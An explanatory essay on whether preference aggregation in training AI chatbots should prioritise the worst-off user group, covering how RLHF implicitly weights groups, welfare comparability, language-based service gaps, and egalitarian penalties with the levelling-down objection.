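# Should AI preference aggregation prioritize the worst-off group, and how much

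## How training on many people's preferences sets one group against another

A company that runs a chatbot usually trains one model for all its users, who want different things. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one user who prefers a detailed answer and another who finds the same answer too verbose. If both get the same model, at least one gets less than they wanted. Preference aggregation is the step that combines many people's preferences into one model, so it determines how much each user has to compromise. The question is whether that step should give extra weight to the people the model serves worst.

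A user group is a set of users whose preferences about model behaviour are treated together, such as speakers of one language or people who like short answers. Group welfare, written u, is a number for how well a model serves a group on average, though what exactly it measures is disputed. An aggregation rule combines the welfare of all the groups into one ranking of possible models. The best-known is the utilitarian rule, which ranks models by total or average welfare and counts each person equally.

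### From paired answers to a trained model

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. The usual way to make it a helpful assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and trained the model to imitate those examples. Then the contractors compared different answers to the same prompt and marked which they liked better.

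Next comes a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r. To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that people will pick each half the time. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that they will pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

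In the last step the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

maximize (average reward) − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) says the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers people compared, and because without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

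The same paper introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). In the exact solution to the penalized problem, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the answer's starting probability times e^(r/β). Solving for the reward gives β times the logarithm of (new probability / starting probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels. The language model can therefore take the place of the reward model and be trained directly on the choices. This simplifies training but does nothing about disagreement between users. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) treats DPO and RLHF together because they are equivalent in its setup.

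Developers now mix human comparisons with other signals. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) covers feedback from AI models in place of human labellers, and automatic checks of mathematics and code. Checkable answers don't remove the conflict between groups, because different people can prefer different correct answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a developer who can verify correctness must still decide what to reward and how much, since they may also care about style or length.

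### One reward model, two groups

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is judging. When two labellers disagree, the fitting procedure treats the disagreement as noise around one shared taste. But labellers disagree a lot. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs agreed about 73% of the time, and they collected only one person's label for most comparisons.

What happens to the disagreement takes two lines of algebra. Suppose group g supplies a share η_g of the comparisons, and its members prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability p_g. In the pooled data, answer 1 then wins with frequency

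p = Σ η_g p_g.

If the reward model predicts a win with probability q, its average loss on this pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = p. So the best fit to the pair is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplied. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives this result and reports experiments in which the reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell as that group's share of the data shrank.

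Suppose group 1 supplies 80% of the comparisons and prefers the detailed answer to the short one 90% of the time, while group 2 supplies the other 20% and prefers the detailed answer only 20% of the time. In the pooled data, the detailed answer wins with frequency 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so the fitted reward gap is ln(0.76/0.24) ≈ 1.15 in favour of detail. Fitting each group separately would give gaps of 2.20 for group 1 and −1.39 for group 2. The pooled gap is therefore too small for group 1 and has the wrong sign for group 2.

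The reinforcement step can then make things worse for group 2. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the trained model gives the detailed answer 76% of the time with β = 1, 91% with β = 0.5, and 99% with β = 0.25. At β = 0.25, group 2 gets the answer it prefers 1% of the time, although it supplied a fifth of the data.

The β = 1 case can be pictured as a lottery that, for each question, draws a labeller at random from the training pool and does what that labeller would choose. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under certain assumptions, each person's expected welfare is the same under this lottery as under a model fitted to pooled comparisons. A group's weight is its chance of being drawn, which depends on its share of the labellers. The InstructGPT labellers were mostly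 English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, so a group could be large among users but nearly absent from the training pool.

A developer who watches only overall statistics may miss all this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, one preferring option A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities still matches the overall 50–50 split, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

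### A rule nobody chose

Weighting people by their share of the labels is an aggregation rule that arose as a by-product of a statistical method built to recover a single set of tastes from noisy reports. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the more general point that every training objective that learns from preferences contains some rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers intended one.

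Social choice theory is the field that studies such rules, mostly with elections in view. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should borrow from it and decide openly whose judgments to collect and how to combine them. They illustrate why the method of combining matters with 23 voters ranking three options:

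| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three respectable voting methods choose three different winners from these same ballots. Under the Borda count, where an option earns two points for each first place and one for each second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. B wins under ranked pairs, which compares options head to head and drops the narrowest victory when the results form a cycle.

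RLHF turns out to sit close to the first of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, here meaning the probability that a random labeller prefers the answer to a random alternative. The proof, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, also give, is short. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate has to equal its actual average win rate. The predicted win rate rises with the answer's score. So ordering answers by score is the same as ordering them by win rate. (This assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer any score. Real training only approximates it.)

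A win rate mostly reflects how many people prefer an answer and only weakly reflects how much they care, so this does not amount to the utilitarian rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users, say 80%, come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. For the rest, that information may determine whether they can afford to go.

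As a made-up example, measuring welfare in the same units as the Bradley-Terry scores, each high-income student loses 1 when the answer includes the grant, and each low-income student gains 6. Including it is better on average, since 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. But high-income students choose the answer without the grant 73% of the time and low-income students almost never do, so that answer wins about 0.8 × 0.73 ≈ 58% of the pooled comparisons, and training teaches the model to leave the grant out. Raising the low-income students' gain from 6 to 60 would change almost nothing, because they already choose the grant answer nearly every time.

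The error does not always favour the majority's preferred answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that with many candidate answers, Borda tends to reward whatever is broadly acceptable, which can be a bland compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to. This does not guarantee high average welfare. Gölz and colleagues call the worst-case shortfall "distortion" and describe RLHF as fitting the tastes of a "mythical" user who stands in for everyone.

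Wojtowicz and colleagues describe more precisely how ordinary training differs from the utilitarian rule. They treat each pairing of a labeller with a question as one source of data, and consider how total welfare, once the model is in use, would change if that source got slightly more weight in training. At the weighting that maximizes welfare, the effect must be zero for every source, because giving more weight to a source with a positive effect would raise welfare further. Ordinary RLHF guarantees only that the effects average to zero across the training data.

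That is a much weaker condition. Suppose extra weight on a minority's comparisons would raise total welfare at a rate of 3, extra weight on the majority's would lower it at a rate of 0.75, and the two supply 20% and 80% of the data. Then 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. The average condition holds, and a better weighting is sitting right there. In fact the average comes out at zero for any weighting of the data, good or bad, because giving one source more weight means giving the others less. So meeting it is no evidence that a model serves people well. (The theorem assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, which is at best an approximation for real preferences.)

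Even if a developer fixed all this and trained a properly utilitarian model, some people would still do badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues computed the utilitarian optimum from 2,387 people's preferences over chatbot answers and found that it left some of them worse off than a model that picks between answers at random. Ouyang and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that the average preference may be the wrong target where labellers disagree. They suggested that one might give more weight to a minority group's labellers for text that disproportionately affects that group, but did not say how much more.

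### Two groups and a dial

A toy example is enough to make "how much more" a question with numerical answers. Group A is 90% of users and wants full explanations. Group B is 10% and wants short answers. The developer has one dial, x, running from 0 (everything as group A likes it) to 1 (everything as group B likes it), and the setting applies to everybody. Welfare is

u_A = 1 − x² and u_B = 1 − (1 − x)².

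Each group's utility is 1 when the dial is at its preferred end and 0 at the other end, and it falls faster the further the dial moves from the preferred end. Every move between 0 and 1 helps one group and hurts the other, so no move is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes one group better off and neither worse off.

| x | u_A | u_B | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
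| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

The utilitarian rule maximizes the average,

W(x) = 0.9(1 − x²) + 0.1(1 − (1 − x)²).

Its slope is −1.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 − 2x, which is positive below x = 0.1 and negative above it. So the utilitarian choice is x = 0.1, where group A has welfare 0.99 and group B has 0.19. At that point, a small increase in x would help each member of B nine times as much as it would hurt each member of A, but A has nine times as many members, so the total gain would equal the total loss.

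Group size strongly affects this result. If B were 30% of users, the same calculation would put the dial at 0.3 and B's welfare at 0.51, even though its members would want the same things just as strongly as before.

Ordinary preference training can stop short of 0.1. Suppose the labelling pool has the same 90/10 split, each labeller always picks the answer nearer their own end of the dial, and the comparisons cover the dial evenly. Members of A then prefer position x to a fraction 1 − x of the alternatives, and members of B prefer it to a fraction x. The Borda count is 0.9(1 − x) + 0.1x = 0.9 − 0.8x, which is highest at x = 0. If the drift penalty is too weak to matter, group B ends up with nothing, and average welfare is lower than at 0.1. Noisier choices help because how often people pick an answer then gives some information about how much they care. As the choices become very noisy,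 the result approaches 0.1.

There are two separate complaints about how group B fares. The first is that training may miss the utilitarian target, which a utilitarian would also want fixed. The second is that even hitting the target leaves B at 0.19 and A at 0.99, and philosophers have proposed several rival standards for judging such a gap. Egalitarians hold that it is in itself bad, or unjust, if some are worse off than others. Under maximin, the developer chooses the model whose worst-off group is best off. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, so a gain to B can outweigh a somewhat larger total gain to A. Sufficientarians hold that what matters most is that everyone has enough, so their verdict depends on whether 0.19 is enough.

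## What makes one user group worse off than another

To apply any of these standards, a developer has to treat group A's 0.99 and group B's 0.19 as amounts of the same thing. In the dial example, they are defined that way. In practice, a developer mostly has records of which answers people picked, and can't tell from those records alone which group is worse off.

### What choices leave out

The biggest omission is the absolute level of the scores. Bradley-Terry uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every answer's score doesn't change its predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that this constant can differ from one prompt to the next. If each group has its own reward model, the constant can also differ between groups.

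An answer that scores 2 in group A's reward model and −1 in group B's doesn't necessarily serve A better, because the fitting procedure sets each scale's zero arbitrarily and a different convention could reverse the order. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that one should either impose a convention or interpret a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it implies.

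Differences between scores carry more information, but they mix two things. Write a person's chance of picking answer 1 as

P = σ(k(u₁ − u₂)),

where u is how good each answer really is for that person and k is how consistently their choices follow it. Only the product of k and the welfare gap affects the choices. Someone with a gap of 1 and k = 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, and so does someone with a gap of 2 and k = 0.5. So a labeller who cares a lot but skims can produce the same data as one who cares half as much and reads carefully. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity for players in competitive games: if you multiply both the rewards and the randomness by the same factor, the predicted behaviour stays the same. If one group's labellers work in a second language, or hurry because they earn by the task, their fitted rewards will make the group look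 as if it cares less than it does.

Inconsistent labellers may also have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme of harmful prompts with how much they vary across prompts drawn at random from that person's history. A high ratio of the first to the second may mean that the person made up an opinion on the spot, or that the measurement went wrong.

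### How comparisons can hide intensity

The usual way around the consistency problem is to assume that k is the same for everyone. Gölz and colleagues do this, and also assume that each person's utility for each answer lies between 0 and 1. Even then, pooled comparisons can conceal how much people care. The "distortion" of a training method, which came up earlier as a worst-case shortfall, is precisely the ratio

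(best average utility any permitted model could give) / (average utility the trained model gives),

taken for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 2 means that users could on average have been twice as well off.

Gölz and colleagues prove that some distortion is unavoidable by using a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. For example, suppose k = 5 and there are a hundred possible answers. About 20% of users get utility 1 from one special answer and 0 from the others. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from every ordinary answer and 0 from the special one. The minority picks the special answer over an ordinary one 99% of the time and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so overall it wins half its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent between any two ordinary answers, so those comparisons also split evenly.

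Every answer therefore beats every other answer half the time, so the data can't be used to identify the special one. The special answer gives an average utility of 0.20, while each of the others gives 0.08. That is almost 2.5 times the average utility of a method that can only guess.

With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below (k/2)(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)) when there are many possible answers. This bound is about 1.1 at k = 1, 2.5 at k = 5 and 5 at k = 10. It rises with k because a higher k means more consistent choices, and so fewer of the occasional mistakes that reveal how much is at stake for users. Noisier choices helped in the dial example for the same reason.

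*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, ordinary reward fitting gives the least weight to users with the firmest preferences. The fitted reward is a weighted average of users' preferences, and each user's weight is p(1 − p) averaged over the pairs of answers, where p is the user's chance of picking the first answer. A pair contributes 0.25 to that average if the user is equally likely to pick either answer, but only 0.0475, about a fifth as much, if they pick one answer 95% of the time. The paper's alternative method uses only which answer wins more often, and it recovers the average ranking if users' departures from the average are symmetric. A small group with an intense preference breaks that symmetry, so the method doesn't help in the case that matters most here.

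Asking each person more questions helps. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split evenly between two camps with strong opposing preferences. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences, and the time a labeller takes to choose also gives information about how strong the preference is. Halpern and colleagues infer that any welfare objective can then be used, including egalitarian ones. That inference seems a bit hasty, because the utility formula in the linear models they discuss has a built-in zero, so the utility levels come from the model rather than from people's choices.

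### What each rule needs to know

How much this matters depends on the aggregation rule. Kenneth Arrow proved that if welfare cannot be compared between people at all, no rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy a short list of weak conditions, such as following unanimous preferences and not letting one person dictate the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains how different kinds of comparability make different rules possible. The table includes the rules from that entry and parity, which selects the option with the smallest gap between groups.

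| Rule | What must be comparable between groups | Changes to the numbers that leave the ranking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Differences | Multiply all welfare by one positive number; add any constant to each group |
| Maximin | Levels | Apply the same increasing function to every group |
| Parity | Levels, including the sizes of gaps | Multiply all welfare by one positive number; add the same constant to every group |
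| Power function (prioritarian) | Levels, differences and a meaningful zero | Multiply all welfare by one positive number |
| Threshold (fewest people below it) | Levels relative to the threshold | Apply any increasing function to each group that keeps the threshold in place |

The power function in the table adds up u^(1−γ)/(1−γ) over people, where u is a person's welfare and γ sets how much extra weight the worse-off get. Moving the zero of the welfare scale changes how strong that priority is. At γ = 1 each term becomes ln u, and the units of welfare stop mattering because ln(au) = ln a + ln u. Rescaling one group's welfare then only adds a constant, though the placement of each group's zero still matters.

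The dial shows how the first two rows differ. If we add 0.5 to all of group B's welfare scores, the utilitarian choice stays at x = 0.1, because total welfare rises by the same amount at every setting. The maximin choice moves from 0.5 to 0.25, because B now needs less help to match A. If we double B's scores instead, the utilitarian choice moves too, from 0.1 to 0.18.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) proves that a planner who can compare differences in people's utility but not levels, and who otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, has to be a utilitarian. Such a planner can't tell who is worse off and so can't favour them, which means the result reflects a lack of information rather than showing that utilitarianism is correct.

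The same encyclopedia entry reports a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers (1978) for the case where welfare levels and differences can both be compared between people, but the welfare scale has no meaningful zero. Suppose a rule meets Arrow-style conditions, treats everyone alike, ignores people whom a decision doesn't affect, and doesn't always let the best-off person have their way. Then it must be either utilitarian, except possibly in how it handles ties, or leximin, which is maximin with ties broken by the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Under those conditions, a rule can give the worst-off an intermediate degree of priority only if the scale has a meaningful zero.

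### Where comparable levels could come from

One option is to normalize, as in the dial example, by setting each group's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. This makes the numbers comparable by assuming that getting one's way matters equally to everybody, which is often false. In the college-advice example, mentioning the Pell Grant was better on average only because each low-income student had six times as much at stake. Normalizing removes that difference by setting both stakes to 1, so including the grant comes out worse by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

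Another option is to ask people to rate answers on a scale, but people use scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Some raters spread their scores widely, some keep them close together, and some score higher overall. Raj fitted a slope and an offset for each rater, pulled them towards the population average to avoid overfitting, and reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3. Correcting by demographic group would not have been enough. Of six traits, including education and English fluency, only gender had a reliable relationship with the offset, and it explained under 2% of the variation.

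This kind of correction makes sense for predicting ratings, but it is risky for finding the worst-off group. A rater with a low offset may be a harsh judge or may be getting less out of the model, and the ratings look the same either way. If the developer treats every offset as a matter of style, it removes the differences in level that maximin depends on.

Reported satisfaction can also make a group look better or worse off than it is. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews the worry that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. Users who have only ever had poor answers in their language may expect little and rate a mediocre answer highly, and a rule that prioritizes low ratings would then give them no priority. The encyclopedia entry on social choice raises the opposite problem of expensive tastes, where people look badly off because they are hard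 to please. Preferences can also rest on false information. For example, a user may be pleased with a confident but wrong answer about a medicine.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that developers should not treat preferences as the basic target at all. People's choices depart from their interests systematically, for example through framing effects and loss aversion, so treating their mistakes as random noise gives the wrong utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an assistant with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. Groups could then be compared by how well the assistant meets those standards for each of them. For example, if a good assistant should understand what it reads, developers can test whether it does so equally well for every group.

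### Which users models serve worse

The best recent measurements are of language. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models from five laboratories the same articles in 18 languages. They changed only the language of the article and kept the question, the correct answer and the language of the reply the same. Scores on the harder questions averaged 0.456 when the article was in English and were 0.078 lower in the other languages, a drop of about 17%. All five models showed a gap, and it tended to be larger for languages with fewer digital resources.

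The scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, and they tracked human judgments of adequacy only weakly. But human judges who compared answers directly also preferred those from higher-resource languages, in 62% of the cases where they had a preference. So the direction of the effect looks solid, though its exact size is less certain.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested over 50 models by having them translate English text into 29 languages and back, then scoring how much of the meaning survived. Quality had a 0.86 correlation with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that developers use for training. English makes up 41% of that collection, and Fijian about 0.0001%. Models did much worse in low-resource languages, though the gap is shrinking with successive releases.

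Results on open models are starker. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) used a test where guessing gives 50%. The best models scored almost 99% in the languages with the most resources, but every model scored between 60% and 69% in those with the fewest. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model it tested did better in English than on average across 14 African languages, though these were older models such as GPT-4.1.

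These tests are less informative about dialects. Burkert and colleagues chose languages with a widely accepted written standard, leaving out languages such as Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. This makes scoring cleaner but excludes some of the speakers one might expect models to serve worst. Test scores also don't measure welfare directly, because a bilingual user can switch to English and lose little, while someone who speaks only the lower-resource language can't.

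### Level, shortfall or gain

Even if welfare scores were perfectly comparable across groups, the "worst-off" group could mean at least three things: the group with the lowest welfare, the group furthest below the welfare it would have with the best model the developer could have built for it, or the group that gained the least over the starting model. Here are three invented groups that share one model.

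| Group | Starting model | Trained model | Group's best achievable | Shortfall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of a low-resource language | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| People who want short answers | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Fiction writers | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The language group has the lowest level, the short-answer group has the largest shortfall, and the fiction writers have the smallest gain. Which group a developer would help as the worst-off therefore depends on which of these measures the developer uses.

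The case for shortfall is that it measures what a group loses by sharing a model with others. Tilting the shared model all the way towards the language group would raise its welfare by only 0.05, possibly at great cost to everyone else. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use a yardstick of this kind, dividing the welfare a group could get from its own best fixed mix of answers by the welfare it actually gets. (Their algorithm, GLHF, can give different groups different answers.)

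Shortfall is a flawed measure because its ceiling depends on earlier decisions. If a developer collects hardly any text in a language, the best achievable model for its speakers will be poor, and their shortfall will look small. The narrowing gap in M-GATE suggests that such ceilings can change a lot within a few model generations. So shortfall seems suited to deciding how to balance groups' interests within a fixed model, but not where to spend next year's data budget.

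Measuring gains has a different problem because it treats the starting model as a fair baseline. Suppose the dial starts at x = 0, exactly where group A wants it. Moving it to the utilitarian setting of 0.1 raises group B's welfare by 0.19 and lowers group A's by 0.01. A therefore counts as the worst-off group, even though its welfare is still 0.99. Maximin applied to gains would leave the dial at 0 and B with nothing. Still, measuring gains can reveal harm that levels alone don't show. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* reports that models scored lower after the training that turns them into assistants than before it, and that the loss was larger for lower-resource languages. The groups with the lowest levels on that test therefore also had the worst gains.

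The size of the gap also depends on which group is used for comparison. In da Silva and Eicher's study, the 16 lower-resource languages fell 0.077 behind English on average, but only 0.016 behind Portuguese, which has plenty of digital text. Most of the gap is therefore between English and all the other languages, including Portuguese.

### Small, badly served and disadvantaged

People often use "minority" for three different things: a group with few members, a group that the model serves badly, and a group that is disadvantaged in life generally. The low-income students in the college example are all three, so the case for helping them is easy to make, but often a group fits only one or two of these descriptions.

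Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers and Finnish 5.5 million, yet Burkert and colleagues place Tagalog in a lower resource tier, because much of the Philippine internet is in English. *Nsanku* (2026), which tested 19 models on Ghanaian languages, likewise found no simple relationship between translation quality and number of speakers. A rule that boosts small groups would therefore often favor groups that aren't the worst off.

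Users whom a chatbot serves badly may still have good lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines priority in terms of each individual's well-being over a whole lifetime. If the users who want short answers are prosperous lawyers, they would be among the last people to whom a prioritarian would give extra weight, even though the chatbot serves them badly.

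Which group gets priority can depend on whether welfare is measured by service or by lifetime well-being. One prioritarian formula, the logarithm, weights a small benefit by 1 divided by the recipient's welfare. Applied to service at x = 0.1, it gives a benefit to someone in group B 0.99/0.19 ≈ 5.2 times the weight of the same benefit to someone in group A. If lifetime well-being is 80 for members of B and 50 for members of A, applying the formula to lifetime well-being gives B's benefits 50/80 ≈ 0.63 times the weight of A's, so group A gets priority instead.

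A developer could reply that it controls only the service, knows little about users' lives, and owes its users decent service whoever they are. That position is reasonable, but the usual arguments for prioritarianism don't establish that providers have this obligation. The two approaches differ least when the service affects something important, such as whether a student can afford college.

### Persons or groups

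The utilitarian rule counts persons, which is why it puts the dial at 0.1. If the developer counts the two groups equally, it maximizes

0.5(1 − x²) + 0.5(1 − (1 − x)²),

whose slope is 1 − 2x, so the choice moves to x = 0.5. Both groups then have welfare of 0.75, and the average over all users falls from 0.91 to 0.75. Each member of B counts nine times as much as each member of A.

Maximin also chooses 0.5, but only because the example is symmetric. If we double B's welfare scores, counting groups equally moves the dial further towards B, to 0.67, because B now has more to gain. Maximin instead moves it away from B, to 0.27, because B is no longer so badly off. Counting groups equally favours small groups whether or not they are doing badly.

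It also makes the answer depend on how one draws the groups. Suppose someone splits group A into nine groups of equal size, all with the same preferences. B is now one group in ten, so equal counting puts the dial back at 0.1, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Multilingual benchmarks have the same problem when they average over languages, because a language with a million speakers then counts as much as one with a hundred million. That average is a sensible measure of how models handle languages, but it doesn't measure how well they serve people.

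Splitting a group changes the maximin result when it uncovers people who are doing worse than the rest, but not when all the group's members are equally well off. Suppose 5% of group A use screen readers that make long answers nearly useless, and get 0.10 from the model instead of 0.99. Group A's average falls only to 0.95, so A still looks very well served. But these people are worse off than anyone in group B, and they make up 4.5% of all users.

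Averages for overlapping groups can hide the users who are worse off. For example, a developer might divide users by age (young or old) and by language (native speaker or not), with a quarter of users in each combination. If young native speakers and old non-native speakers have welfare of 0.5 and everyone else has 1, then the young, the old, the native speakers and the non-native speakers all average 0.75. A developer who checks age and language separately will find no inequality, although half the users are twice as well off as the other half.

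Measuring every combination of traits separately would fix this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Brodkey and colleagues note that K overlapping groups can produce up to 2^K of them. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024, so 10,000 labellers spread evenly would leave about ten in each. If individual welfare has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of ten people has a standard error of about 0.09. Even if every combination had the same true welfare of 0.75, the lowest measured average would probably be around 0.45, and maximin would direct the model towards a group whose low average was only sampling error. Merging the combinations gives steadier averages but hides the screen-reader users within group A again.

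## Equality between groups and the levelling down objection

With the dial at its utilitarian setting of x = 0.1, group A has a welfare of 0.99 and group B has 0.19. An egalitarian objects to the gap of 0.80 itself, not just to B's low welfare. If A fell to 0.19 as well, B's members would be no better off, but on some egalitarian views the situation would be better in one respect. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that makes sense. The dispute matters to developers because a common way to make machine learning "fair" is to shrink a gap between groups by whatever means reduces accuracy the least.

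### Why a gap might be wrong

*Equality and Priority* (Parfit 1997) gives the usual classification of these views. Telic egalitarians think that inequality is bad in itself. Many of them object only when people are worse off "through no fault or choice of theirs", so they wouldn't object if someone were worse off because they picked a weaker chatbot to save money. Deontic egalitarians think we should sometimes aim for equality for another moral reason, usually justice, and don't think inequality is bad in itself. For example, a person who hands out a shared good may wrong those who get less.

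Parfit separates telic from deontic egalitarianism with a case he calls the Divided World. Nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic, and the two halves of humanity don't know about each other. One half is at 100 and the other at 200. If everyone were at 145 instead, the average would fall from 150. The inequality also has no bad effects, since people can't envy or dominate others they don't know about. A telic egalitarian can still say that equality at 145 would be better, but a deontic egalitarian can't, because nobody has done anything wrong.

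Deontic egalitarians therefore care about how a gap arose. In *Equality or Priority?*, the longer lecture behind that paper, Parfit (1995) imagines that we are about to divide resources equally when a gust of wind scatters them unevenly. If we wanted equal shares only to avoid favouritism, we have nothing to correct, because nobody chose the uneven split. But if we thought equal shares were the right result, we may still have a reason to redistribute. Similarly, an AI developer didn't cause the web to contain very little Fijian, but it did decide what data to collect, whom to hire as labellers and when to release the model.

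Some deontic views are narrower still and give equal shares only to those who helped produce the good. Applied to training data, such a view would leave out the speakers who contributed the least text, and the model often serves those speakers worst.

Egalitarians also differ in how much they value things other than equality. A pure egalitarian cares only about equality, and so can't say that 0.75 for both groups is better than 0.19 for both. Hardly anyone holds this view. Pluralist egalitarians care about both equality and the total benefit to people. Parfit divides them by what they say about a change that benefits some people, harms nobody and increases inequality. Moderates say such a change is worse in one way but always better on balance. Strong egalitarians say it is sometimes worse on balance.

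### A penalty on the gap

The simplest way to turn pluralist egalitarianism into a training objective is to subtract a penalty for inequality:

maximize (average welfare) − λ × |u_A − u_B|,

where λ says how much average welfare a developer would give up to close the gap by one unit. In the dial example, the gap is (1 − x²) − (1 − (1 − x)²) = 1 − 2x for any x up to 0.5. Average welfare has slope 0.2 − 2x, and the penalty term adds 2λ, so the best setting satisfies 0.2 − 2x + 2λ = 0. That gives

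x = 0.1 + λ,

until the groups are equal at λ = 0.4. Raising λ further changes nothing, because moving the dial past 0.5 would open a gap in the other direction.

| λ | x | u_A | u_B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 or more | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 nearly doubles B's welfare and lowers average welfare by only 0.01. Later increases in λ lower the average more.

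Egalitarian theory gives little help with choosing λ. Parfit compares a world where everyone is at 150 with one where half are at N and half at 200, and asks how high N must be for the unequal world to be better. He thinks the question may be hard to answer for values of N between, say, 120 and 150, and that it may have no exact answer. Under the penalty above, the two worlds tie at N = 120 if λ = 0.125, and at N = 150 if λ = 0.5. Someone with Parfit's uncertainty could therefore choose any λ from 0.125 to 0.5, which gives group B between 0.40 and 0.75.

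### When the penalty rewards pure loss

On the dial, everything A gives up buys something for B. That isn't true of every change a developer can make. Suppose B is stuck at 0.19 because the developer has used all the data it can get and knows no way to improve B's service. The developer can still make the model worse for A. Taking an amount δ from each member of A lowers the average by 0.9δ and the gap by δ, so the score changes by

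−0.9δ + λδ = (λ − 0.9)δ.

Making A worse off lowers the score if λ is below 0.9 and raises it if λ is above 0.9, until A is as badly off as B. With λ = 1, for instance, leaving A alone scores 0.91 − 0.80 = 0.11, while lowering A to 0.19 scores 0.19. This is levelling down, which means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off while nobody gains.

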